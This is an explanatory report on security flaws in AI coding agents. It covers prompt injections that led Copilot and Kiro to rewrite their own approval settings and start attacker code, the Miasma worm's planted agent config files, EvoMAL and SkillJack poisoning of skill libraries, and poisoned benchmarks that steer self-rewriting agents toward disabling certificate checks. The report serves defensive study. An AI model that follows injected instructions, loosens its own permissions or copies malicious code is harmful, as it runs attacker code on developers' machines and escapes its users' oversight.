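Copilot's agent mode works inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In mid-2025 it normally asked the developer before running a command, but it changed files in the workspace (the project folder) without asking and saved the changes to disk before the developer could review them. According to *GitHub Copilot*, a report on the flaw by the security blog Embrace The Red, Copilot could change the workspace's settings file. An experimental setting in that file, available in the ordinary version of VS Code, automatically approved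 all of the agent's actions.

An injection in a source file or a web page could lead Copilot to add that setting. The change took effect at once, so Copilot could run the attacker's command with the developer's privileges. The approval check correctly followed the settings file, but the attacker had changed that file through the agent.

Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack on Windows and macOS. A version with invisible instructions also worked, but much less reliably, and some models refused to follow it. Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025, replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it that August. At least two other researchers had found it independently. MITRE's official record for CVE-2025-53773, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives a severity score of 7.8. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although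 the demonstration used a different product.

Blocking that one setting would not have been enough, because a file of automatic tasks and the list of MCP servers could both start programs. Embrace The Red reported these to Microsoft too. Many developers use several agents in the same folder, so one agent could loosen another's rules. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) reports that VS Code now asks the user before its agent changes workspace configuration, but that Kiro did not.

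### Kiro's tasks and tool servers

Kiro is AWS's coding agent, with its own editor built on VS Code. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes how, in 2025, an indirect prompt injection could make the agent reconfigure itself and run an attacker's code. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.1.42 without issuing a CVE. In February 2026, two teams reported new versions of the flaw within ten days of each other.

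Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate found that Kiro could write to the editor's tasks file without approval. An attacker could use this to add a task that runs their code whenever the developer opens the project folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin published on 2 June, credits Cymulate and lists version 0.11 as the fix. There was no workaround for older versions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-10591* classes the flaw as an incorrect permission on a critical resource. This is closer to the cause than "command injection", the label in the Copilot record, because in both products the agent had permission to write to a file that should have been protected.

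The other report concerned the file that lists Kiro's MCP servers. Fishbein (2026) described the flaw in July in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, after joint research with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. They built a web page that looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained hidden text. A developer asked Kiro to open the page and approved the request to fetch it. Kiro then added a server to its list without requesting approval, reloaded the list and started the new server. Kiro sometimes displayed a prompt to approve the changed configuration, but it loaded the configuration regardless of the developer's response.

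The harmless test program sent the computer's name, the user's name and the type of operating system back to the same machine. Fishbein reports that the attack worked within one or two attempts but doesn't give the number of trials. The developer's request told Kiro to follow the instructions on the page, which probably made the attack easier than a request for a summary would have.

Some later accounts, including Daniel Vaughan's *The Kiro MCP Config Rewrite*, identify this second flaw as CVE-2026-10591, but Fishbein writes that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE for it. The confusion is understandable because AWS's bulletin covers "execution-sensitive paths" in general and mentions the tasks file only as an example. AWS told Fishbein's team in April that it had released a fix, and the team confirmed that the attack no longer worked in version 0.11.130.

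### What the protected paths cover

AWS's fix was a list of protected paths, files and folders that Kiro may not change until the user approves. If the user declines, Kiro skips the change and continues with the rest of the task. AWS's *Privacy and security* gave the list as follows in August 2026:

| Protected item | Purpose | How Kiro recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| `.vscode/` | Editor settings, including automatic tasks | Text anywhere in the path |
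| `.code-workspace` | Settings for projects with several folders | Text anywhere in the path |
| `.git/` and `.git` | Files of the version-control program Git | Text anywhere in the path, or exact file name |
| `vscode~` and `git~` | Backup, recovery and lock files | Text anywhere in the path |
| `mcp.json` | The list of MCP servers | Exact file name |
| `.kiroignore` | Rules on which files Kiro should ignore | Exact file name |

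Kiro already had a Supervised mode, in which users reviewed the agent's changes. But in that mode Kiro writes changes to disk as it works and asks for a review at the end of its turn, restoring the old files if the user rejects them. This is fine for source code, which does nothing until someone runs it. But after a change to the server list, Kiro could have started the attacker's program before the review began. The prompt for a protected path appears before the write, in both Supervised mode and the more independent Autopilot mode.

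The list is a denylist of files, so it works only if it covers everything in G. Every new feature that reads a file and starts a program adds to G, so AWS has to keep extending the list. According to AWS's *Permissions* page for Kiro, by November 2026 the agent also had to ask before changing the folders for custom agents, workflows and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session).

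Protected paths also apply to Kiro's file-writing tool, but shell commands have separate approval rules, so a user who trusts a broad range of commands may have allowed some that can change the protected files. VS Code's protection has a similar limit. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that asking for approval before edits to sensitive files is not guaranteed to prevent commands and other tools from changing them, and that modes with automatic approval can bypass the approval request.

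AWS has since changed Kiro to block the agent from writing to Kiro's settings folders, both in the project and in the user's home directory. No user setting can override this block. Kiro still asks for approval before the agent writes to the editor's or Git's files, which an agent may have good reasons to change.

### Prompts, read-only mounts and settings kept elsewhere

Both companies' fixes follow an old rule of computer security that a process should not be able to write the policy that constrains it. An approval prompt applies this rule only weakly, because the agent still proposes the new policy and a person has to notice if something is wrong. A developer who has just asked for a new tool will expect a prompt about the server list, and may approve a malicious entry along with the legitimate one. But a prompt also lets the agent do useful setup work that a flat refusal would block.

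With a read-only mount, the operating system blocks changes to the settings files. The agent can read the files, but every attempt to change them fails, whether it comes from the file tool, a shell command or a program the agent wrote. Vaughan, a blogger who compared Kiro with OpenAI's Codex, explains that Codex's sandbox makes the user's home directory read-only or leaves it out. An attempt to change the settings there produces an error instead of an approval prompt.

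Vaughan concludes that this makes the Kiro attack "structurally impossible" in Codex. That may be true of the settings in the home directory, but Codex also reads some settings from the project folder, where the agent normally needs to write. A mount protects only the files its developers remembered to include, and Claude Code's sandbox once left a settings file unprotected. Users also have to make legitimate changes to the settings outside the agent's session.

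Another approach is to keep the settings outside the workspace, so that a downloaded project cannot bring its own permissions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells VS Code users to put their rules for approving terminal commands in their personal settings rather than the workspace. Kiro keeps each project's permission rules in the user's home directory. However, the server list that Fishbein's team attacked was already in the home directory, and Kiro could still write to it. Moving a file out of the project therefore protects it from the agent only if something also stops the agent from writing to the new location.

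The strongest protection is to keep the settings in a separate location under a separate owner. Companies can give Kiro a policy file that only a computer administrator can change. According to AWS's documentation, this file can forbid actions or require a prompt, but it cannot grant permissions. Claude Code has centrally managed settings that developers cannot override. Adversa AI, the company behind the GuardFall survey, has rarely seen anyone use these settings securely, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

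### What a user agrees to by trusting a project

An attacker doesn't need the agent to change a settings file if the project already contains a malicious one. Editors and coding agents handle this by asking users whether they trust a folder's contents, typically when they first open it. Adversa AI found that once the user accepts this trust prompt, four agents (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI) immediately start the MCP servers listed in the project. The researchers called this an industry-wide convention rather than one company's bug.

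Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report. Its reply to a related report, quoted in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, said the behaviour was "working as designed". In its view, trusting a folder covers the project's configuration and anything the user later checks out into the folder, including other people's branches, and the trust prompt is not meant to prevent malicious changes to a project the user already trusts. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Codex and Gemini CLI follow the same model.

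There is a reasonable case for this position. Developers usually open a project because they intend to run its code, and its build scripts and tests can do as much harm as its settings. If a prompt appeared after every update, most people would soon click through it without reading. Anthropic also treats a failure of the prompt itself as a vulnerability. In CVE-2026-40068, a malicious project could make Claude Code mistake it for a folder the user had already trusted and run its hooks without asking. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068*.

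The argument does not extend to the Copilot and Kiro flaws, because the instructions there could come from a web page whose author the developer had never agreed to trust. Kalendarov and colleagues point out that the user grants trust once, and an injection can happen at any time afterwards.

Companies also disagree about where the boundary lies. Kalendarov and colleagues found that several agents on Windows would run a program planted in the project folder instead of an installed program with the same name. Cursor and OpenAI closed the reports without accepting a vulnerability. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who could replace the program must already have access to the computer, but a downloaded project could contain the planted program. Google accepted its report but had not released a fix when the research appeared. GitHub paid a reward but rated the problem as low severity, even though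 Copilot CLI ran the program before showing its trust prompt. AWS, by contrast, issued two CVEs for this behaviour in Kiro that August in *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026).

### Code that runs before the first prompt

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows how much a user grants by accepting. Codex had already added a second check for hooks, which records a hash of each hook's definition and blocks new or altered hooks until the user reviews them. The hash covers the definition but not the script it refers to.

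The Datadog researchers got the same result without a hook by listing a program among the project's MCP servers. Codex started the program as soon as they opened the trusted project. In Claude Code, they used the project's settings to change where the agent looks for programs. When Claude Code started, it automatically tried to run Git to gather information about the project, but ran a program from the project folder instead. In both tests, the code ran before the user had typed a request. Neither attack involved the model, so training it to resist injections would not have stopped them.

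The user had trusted the project in each of these tests, so the results are consistent with Anthropic's account of what trust means. But they cast doubt on whether a user can make an informed decision to trust a project. Datadog lists hooks, skills, tool servers, editor tasks, environment variables and ordinary programs as places where a project can hide code, and a reviewer would have to check them all. It advises users to treat trusting a project as equivalent to running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no passwords or keys.

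Kiro now does more to limit what happens before the user decides whether to trust a project. Until the user trusts it, Kiro does not load the project's tool servers, custom agents or skills, and asks before every shell command. Kiro stores the user's decision outside the project so that the project cannot change it. However, the command-line version loads the project's configuration without asking when no person is present. Automated runs are common in software testing, so this exception leaves an important group of users without that protection.

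### The Miasma campaign

Attackers were using these files by June 2026. Miasma is a worm, a self-copying program, that steals developers' passwords and keys. On 5 June, someone used a contributor's compromised account to add five files to durabletask, a Microsoft project on GitHub. Kurmi (2026) explains in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that the attacker described the change as a source code edit, but no source code had changed. The attacker also backdated the change to 2020 and marked it to skip the project's automated tests.

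One of the files was the malware, a 4.6 MB program in disguised JavaScript. The other four were there to start it, each through a different tool:

| Tool | Planted file | What started the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Settings with a hook | Beginning a session |
| Gemini CLI | Settings with a hook | Beginning a session |
| Cursor | Standing instructions for the model | The model obeying the instructions |
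| VS Code | An automatic task | Opening the folder |

Only the Cursor file was a prompt injection. It presented the malware as a necessary part of project setup. The other files used documented features that run without involving a model. Pires, Zi and colleagues give a similar account of the Claude, Gemini and VS Code files in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*.

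Kiro's protected paths would not have helped here, because the files came with the project and no agent had to write them. A trust prompt might have stopped a cautious newcomer, but anyone who regularly worked on this genuine Microsoft project had probably trusted it long before. Under the trust model Anthropic defends, those regular contributors' agents would have accepted the new files without another prompt.

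The malware stole credentials for GitHub, npm and the main cloud services. It then used them to copy itself into any project the victim could edit, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. Attackers had used the same contributor's account in May to publish three malicious versions of the durabletask package on PyPI. Kurmi suggests that Microsoft may not have replaced all the stolen credentials after that attack, or that the worm may have stolen new ones.

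Hours after the malicious change, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft projects within 105 seconds, apparently through an automated system. HaystackID's *When the Worm Targets the Assistant* notes that the public record does not establish that all 73 were infected, although several reports said they were. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which published the first list of the disabled projects, called the connection to Miasma circumstantial at the time. Kurmi and Pires and colleagues describe malicious files only in durabletask.

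Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had restored all the projects after a review and had notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected material. Microsoft did not say how many credentials the attackers had stolen. The shutdown also disrupted other companies, whose automated systems used one of the disabled projects to deploy software to Microsoft's cloud. More than 20 developers reported broken systems within hours.

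The worm could also stay on a developer's computer after the infected project was deleted. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) found that Miasma and a related worm search the victim's home directory for the settings files that well-known coding agents load for every project, and add a hook that starts the malware with every session. They leave the developer's existing hooks in place, so the agent appears to work normally. Tenable recommends reviewing changes to these files as carefully as changes to code, and checking their hashes before an agent runs in an automated system.

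## EvoMAL: malicious code copied into an agent's own tools

The hooks that Miasma left behind came from an attacker, so a developer who knew where to look could find and delete them. Malicious code is harder to find when the agent wrote it. Agents that keep a skill library can write new tools by imitating existing ones. If an existing tool contains an attacker's code, the agent may copy that code into the new tool.

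### Running a tool and imitating it

An agent with a skill library goes through the same loop for each task:

1. It retrieves the few tools whose descriptions best match the task.
2. It reuses one of them or writes a new one.
3. It stores any new tool, so that later tasks can retrieve it.

If L is the library and s(x) is the tool the agent writes for task x, the library grows by the rule

L ← L ∪ {s(x)}

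Some libraries also accept tools from strangers. Suppose the spreadsheet agent has to total travel costs by department, and an attacker has added a tool called `sum_by_category` to its library, with an extra line that prints "hello". If the agent runs that tool, the attacker's code runs under a name the attacker chose. A developer can block that name or require a trusted publisher's signature.

The agent might instead read the tool as an example and write its own, `travel_by_department`, copying the extra line along with the useful parts. The stranger's tool never runs. The agent chose the new tool's name, and nothing connects the tool to the stranger. It stays in the library even if the developer deletes `sum_by_category`.

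### Unsafe tools without an attacker

Agents can fill a library with unsafe tools even if nobody attacks them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was an ordinary request, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, for which the agent might write and save a tool. The second was a similar request in which carelessness could do harm, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file designed to end up outside the folder.

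The agent handled the second task unsafely in 14 to 19 of the 25 cases, depending on the model (56% to 76%, with an average of 65.5%). The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but only GPT-4o reached 76%. In about half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool had a vulnerability, while in the others the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new task required. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eight models tested, also judged the results and had the lowest unsafe rate, so the ranking may be unreliable.

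In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. The agent later reused the tool unchanged on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could help identify patients.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would adopt malicious code from outside. They inserted such code into eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 27 of the 371, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B refused one each. Telling the models to assess each sample's safety before converting it raised the refusal rate to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are now old, but newer ones that the AI Now Institute tested in 2026 also ran malicious code they were supposed to review.

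### What EvoMAL measured

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack on the second step of the loop, where the agent writes a new tool. It assumes that the attacker can only publish a few tools in a shared library before the agent starts work, and cannot see the model, its prompts or the victim's tasks. The attack does not require the agent to run the planted tools.

The researchers planted eight tools among 232 ordinary ones. Each planted tool did a useful programming job but also contained code to steal secrets, wrapped in extra code designed to make a model copy it. The secrets were fake, and the server that received them was on the same machine.

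The agents worked on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. For each task, an agent saw the source code of the five library tools that matched best and had to write a reusable tool of its own. It could not call the retrieved tools, so any infection had to come from copying. Wu and colleagues define the self-poisoning rate as

(tasks on which the agent adds a newly written malicious tool to the library) ÷ (all tasks)

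At least one planted tool was among the five on 120 of the 153 tasks. This number was the same for every model, because the models played no part in the search. The differences between them come from how often they copied what they saw:

| Model | Tasks with a new malicious tool, of 153 | Self-poisoning rate | Tasks counted in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64 | 41.8% | 21 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 57 | 37.3% | 18 |
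| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56 | 36.6% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 23.5% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 | 20.3% | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 31 | 20.3% | 3 |

In the control, the planted tools contained neither the wrapper nor the harmful code. Its counts are above zero, apparently because the agents sometimes copied harmless code that the study's test for copying also picked up. Subtracting the control leaves an effect of 18 to 32 percentage points, which is still large for eight tools that nobody ran. The copies also worked, and with DeepSeek they sent stolen data to the researchers' server on 62 tasks.

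Wu and colleagues then removed the wrapper and left only the harmful code. DeepSeek's rate fell to 11.1%, or 17 tasks. They conclude that self-poisoning is inherent to agents that write tools from what they read, and that the wrapper only amplifies it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because they ran this test on only one model, and 17 is fewer than the 21 tasks counted in that model's control, where there was nothing harmful to copy.

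An attacker can also target one kind of task by changing only the planted tools' names and descriptions, so that the search finds them more often. This method produced the study's highest rate, 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks), for Qwen3 on problems involving the testing tool pytest. The control for those tasks was already 7 of 15. A better guide to what targeting can achieve is the models' rates over all 85 targeted tasks, which were of three kinds. Those rates ranged from 35.3% to 63.5%.

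### Copies of copies

To find out whether an infection could outlast its source, Wu and colleagues ran the tasks once and then for five more rounds. After each round, they replaced half of the library's tools, excluding the planted ones, with tools the agent had just written. In one version, they also removed the planted tools after the first round, as a library's operator would after discovering them.

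Qwen3's self-poisoning rate rose to 68% anyway. By then, it was copying the harmful code only from tools it had written itself. Gemma's rate rose slightly and Devstral's stayed about the same, so three of the six models remained infected. GPT-OSS's rate halved, and the infection almost disappeared in MiniMax and DeepSeek.

DeepSeek had copied the most to begin with. But its infected tools were so specific that, in the 765 tasks of the later rounds, the search never retrieved one. Qwen3 wrote more general tools, which kept matching new tasks. Wu and colleagues express this with a formula from epidemiology:

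ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies an infected tool it has retrieved, q is the number of tasks per round that retrieve the tool, and φ is the share of newly written tools that stay in the library. The infection should spread if ρ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For example, if ten tasks per round retrieve an infected travel-cost tool, the agent copies it 30% of the time, and half of the new tools stay, ρ is 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

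The formula shows why frequent copying isn't enough, but it predicted the results badly. Estimated ρ was above 1 for all six models, yet the infection grew in only two. The researchers had tested each infected tool separately to measure how often the search would find it, whereas in the full library the tools competed for five places.

The infection's growth also depended on how quickly the library was replaced. With DeepSeek and the planted tools still present, the infection did not grow when the researchers replaced a quarter of the library each round. When they replaced three quarters, the infection rate reached 60.1% and was still rising. A library that keeps most of its older tools should therefore be less prone to an infection that keeps growing.

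### How far the result carries

Wu and colleagues use "skill" only for an executable tool that the agent wrote itself, which excludes the instruction files called skills in Claude Code and tools that an agent only calls through MCP. They found similar rates when they ran DeepSeek inside Claude Code and OpenHands, another coding agent, so the effect does not depend on their own harness. But they supplied the retrieved tools in those tests. Someone who uses Claude Code without such a library is not exposed to this particular attack.

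The choice of tasks also favoured copying, because the 153 tasks were those whose descriptions mentioned the sort of programming tools the attacker had planted. DeepSeek's rate was 18.7% on the other 347 tasks and 25.8% on all 500, or 129 tasks. It copied planted code on 84% of the tasks from the pytest project and on none from SymPy, a mathematics library.

An agent also has to retrieve a planted tool before it can copy it, which is less likely in a large library. When the researchers cut the number of ordinary tools from 232 to 64, DeepSeek's rate rose from 41.8% to 60.1%. The planted tools made up 3.4% of the original library. Malicious entries seem to be much rarer in real marketplaces. An audit that Wu and colleagues cite found 157 among 98,380 skills, or about 0.16%. An attacker could partly offset this by targeting a common kind of task. Even a single planted tool among the 232 led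 to copies on 30 of the 153 tasks.

### What the defences caught

Wu and colleagues tested four existing kinds of detector on the planted tools, the copies, and harmless tools from both the original library and the agents.

| Detector | Planted tools caught | Copies caught | Harmless library tools flagged | Harmless agent-written tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
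| Code scanner | 100% | 85% | 8% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after the attacker changes one line | 25% | 7% | 8% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Injection classifier | 100% | 11% | 47% | 43% |

The blocklist raises no false alarms but cannot catch copies. Even a list of every planted name, which no defender would have in advance, missed all 275 copies. The code scanner does much better until the attacker adapts, because most of its success came from recognising one replaceable line. The injection classifier, a small model trained to spot prompt injections, caught every planted tool but would also have rejected about 109 of the 232 harmless ones.

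Another filter examined each new tool when the agent tried to save it. This kept all the copies out of the library, but the check came too late, as with Flowise's validator, because the agent ran its tools before saving them. The harmful code had already run on 49 tasks. The filter also flagged 17% of harmless tools of a similar form.

The most effective defence in the tests was a short statement in the agent's system prompt that retrieved code may be compromised and that the model should not copy parts the task does not need. With this instruction, the self-poisoning rate was at most 6.7% (one task out of 15) across all the tests. On the main set of tasks it was at most 1.3%, and no harmful code ran. None of the models completed significantly fewer tasks, although some also reused less of the harmless code.

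The wording matters, because vaguer advice to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at about 30%. The specific version still worked against several wrappers that the researchers had rewritten to evade it, but they did not test an attacker who could read the instruction and optimise against it. A model also may not follow the instruction. Developers of such agents should probably include it because it adds almost no overhead, but they shouldn't rely on it alone.

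### Quarantine and signatures

Wu and colleagues also propose a stricter defence, which they analysed mathematically but did not test. It divides the library into two levels. The agent can retrieve tools only from the first, where a curator has signed every tool with a key the agent cannot reach. The curator also keeps a log of approved entries. Every tool the agent writes goes into the second level, a quarantine that the search excludes.

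Let s′ be an infected tool written by the agent, and R(x, L) the set of tools that the agent retrieves for a later task x. The guarantee is

Pr[s′ ∈ R(x, L)] ≤ negl(λ)

where λ sets the strength of the signatures and negl(λ) is a probability that becomes vanishingly small as λ increases. The agent could retrieve its infected tool only if someone forged a signature. This holds for any model and any wrapper, because nobody has to recognise the malicious code.

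The guarantee does not cover the first copy of a malicious tool. If the curator signs such a tool by mistake, the agent can still imitate it and run the result. The gate only prevents that copy from leading to more copies. The proof also assumes that quarantined code cannot get back to the model another way, such as through an error message or a summary in the agent's memory.

In return, the agent loses much of the benefit of writing tools. If the spreadsheet agent saves a good routine for travel costs, it cannot find the routine next quarter and has to write it again. The curator could review new tools and release the safe ones, but the protection would then depend on how often the curator makes mistakes, as with an approved package registry. A company could realistically review a few tools a week, but the agents in the experiment wrote one for every task, which would soon overwhelm a human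 curator.

Two widely used open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, show the difference an approval step makes. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried 40 attacks on each. Hermes writes skills from its conversations without asking the user and, by default, does not scan them. All 40 attacks on it left a malicious skill behind. Scanning might not have helped much, because the scanner Hermes uses for skills from outside blocked only one of the 40. OpenClaw held all 40 for the user's approval. Lin and colleagues count that as a complete success for the defense, although a real user might have approved some of them.

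Automated review could reduce the curator's work. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that writes its own safety checks. The system runs each new check in a container, and a separate agent audits the results before the check enters the library. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, proposes trusting a skill more after it has behaved reliably many times and withdrawing that trust after one violation. Both approaches could miss code that stays inactive until a particular condition occurs.

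A tool's approval has to apply to its code, not its name, whoever approves it. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends hashing the tool's code and everything it depends on, so that any change triggers another review. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) adds a publisher's signature and repeats the check before the tool runs. Under either scheme, the agent's `travel_by_department` could not inherit an approval given to `sum_by_category`. As with packages, though, neither scheme would help if a reviewer had approved the infected copy.

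### SkillJack and poisoned experience

An attacker may not need to plant a tool, because some agents use a language model to turn records of earlier work into reusable skills. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) put false records into this process. The attacker cannot edit the skill library but can add a record to the agent's history, for instance through a pool of experience that many users share. The record presents a harmful action as an ordinary part of a legitimate task, and the agent's own software turns the record into a skill.

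The extraction also made the harmful action harder to recognise. A language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records, but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX extracted from them. This was partly because the new skills had harmless-sounding names and descriptions. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged three when it saw each skill in full and 11 when it saw only the contents. Human and automated reviewers might therefore do better to read a skill's code before its description.

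Ying and colleagues report attack success rates of 56.2% for SkillX and 89.2% for a second system, Anything2Skill. These rates can't be compared with EvoMAL's because nobody ran the attacks. A task counted as a success if the system selected a skill that an automated check flagged as harmful. Such selections were also likely because 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library and all 30 in the Anything2Skill library came from poisoned records. All the results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

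The persistence result is more relevant to EvoMAL. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, the poisoned skills took effect on ten, and they still took effect on eight after the researchers deleted the original records. The paper's abstract reports this as an 80% persistence rate, though the numbers are small. The skills persisted because the system stores them separately, so deleting a record does not delete the skill made from it. Unlike EvoMAL's copies, these skills did not copy themselves.

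Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Experience Becomes Instruction* that a small share of false records can be enough to introduce unwanted behaviour into a skill. They supplied three of the 30 records in each batch, and the behaviour appeared in the resulting skill in 546 of 600 trials on SkillClaw, which learns from many users' sessions, and in 369 of 600 on another system. They examined only the text of the skills and had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. *SkillPoison* (2026) uses records that contain no explicit malicious instructions. Each action is valid where it occurs, and the harm comes from the agent applying it too widely, so a scan for malicious content may find nothing.

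Prompts that tell an agent to verify its skills help only when the agent uses a skill. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) reports that two such prompts reduced harmful responses but did not stop agents from creating and storing malicious skills. Ying and colleagues recommend that every skill keep a link to the records it came from, so that deleting a record triggers a review of the skills based on it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, similarly calls for a log of every addition, revision and merger.

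The same idea would work for EvoMAL. The harness already has a list of the tools it showed the model before the model wrote a new one, and it could save that list with the new tool. After finding a malicious tool in the library, a developer could look up every tool the agent wrote after being shown that one, then every tool it wrote after being shown those, and so remove or inspect them all.

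## Poisoned benchmarks in agents that rewrite themselves

The agents that EvoMAL attacks add tools to a program but otherwise leave it as its developers wrote it. Some research agents also edit their own source code and prompts, test the new version on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring), and build later versions from the ones that scored well. Selection depends on the score, and nobody has to approve each change, so an attacker who supplies the benchmark can influence how the agent changes.

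### How the agents choose their next version

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes part of its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a language model, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

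1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well and have produced few new versions so far.
2. A language model reads the log of the parent's attempts at the benchmark, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts the benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

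The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the harness around the language model. A run of 80 cycles took about two weeks and raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of GitHub problems also used to test EvoMAL, from 20% to 50%. Among other changes, the agent gave itself a more precise editing tool and began making several attempts at each problem. In a more recent comparison, from *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine raised an agent's score on another set, SWE-bench Pro, from 60.0% to 86.7%.

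Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system, known as SICA. The best version so far always makes the next edit, and "best" means the highest value of

U = 0.5s + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300))

where s is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c is the cost per problem in dollars and t is the time in seconds. The value is halved if the agent runs out of time. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The formula has no term for security, so a version that writes insecure code loses nothing unless one of the benchmark's tests detects it.

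In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the diagnosis step, and the agent cannot edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. This let the system improve at tasks other than coding. For example, it learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The language model, tasks and scoring stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parent agents was also fixed.

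### What the developers did about safety

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers ran every version in an isolated sandbox with time limits and limited network access. They monitored the changes and kept the full archive so that they could trace and undo any change. The Hyperagents team used Docker containers without general internet access and published its logs. SICA's developers emphasised observation, with a web page that displays each step the agent takes and a second language model, the overseer, that checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can stop it.

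Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they warned that changes made only to raise a benchmark score might introduce vulnerabilities, which could grow worse over successive versions. Robeyns and colleagues suggested adding safety tests to the benchmark. These remarks concern benchmarks that leave out safety, and a benchmark deliberately designed to do harm is a harder problem.

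### Thompson's compiler

The idea of a program that corrupts its own successors long predates language models. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and is itself a program that needs compiling. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described adding two pieces of hidden code to a compiler. The first detected the program that checks users' passwords and made it accept an extra password that Thompson knew. The second detected the compiler's own source code and inserted both pieces into the compiled result. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete the hidden code from the source, and every later compiler would still contain it, although reading the source would not reveal it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

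Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether something similar could happen to a coding agent that rewrites itself. They assumed that the first version, or seed agent, was uncompromised and that the attacker could not tamper with its code or its language model. The attacker controlled only the benchmark, and could publish a new one or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one. The attack would succeed if later versions of the agent wrote insecure code on clean tasks outside the benchmark.

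Gao and colleagues describe self-evolving agents with the formula f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where τ is the record and r is the feedback. The supplier's comment cell was a single observation in τ. A poisoned benchmark gives the attacker much more control, because it sets the tasks that produce all of τ and also determines r.

### A benchmark that only insecure code can pass

The most successful attack involved certificates. When a program fetches exchange rates over HTTPS, it checks a certificate showing that the server belongs to the address. If a programmer turns this check off, the program still works, but someone who controls the network in between could impersonate the server and send false rates. Turning it off is sometimes reasonable, such as when connecting to an internal test server with a self-signed certificate, which no outside authority has vouched for.

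Roesner and Kohno wrote two sets of five programming tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS. In the clean set, the test servers had trusted certificates. The poisoned set was identical except that the certificates were self-signed, which the tasks did not mention. Code that checked certificates failed the tests, so an agent could pass only by turning the check off. The tasks contained no instruction to write insecure code, so a filter that looks for injected prompts would have found nothing.

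Selection then favours the insecure versions. In Hyperagents, the chance that a version becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

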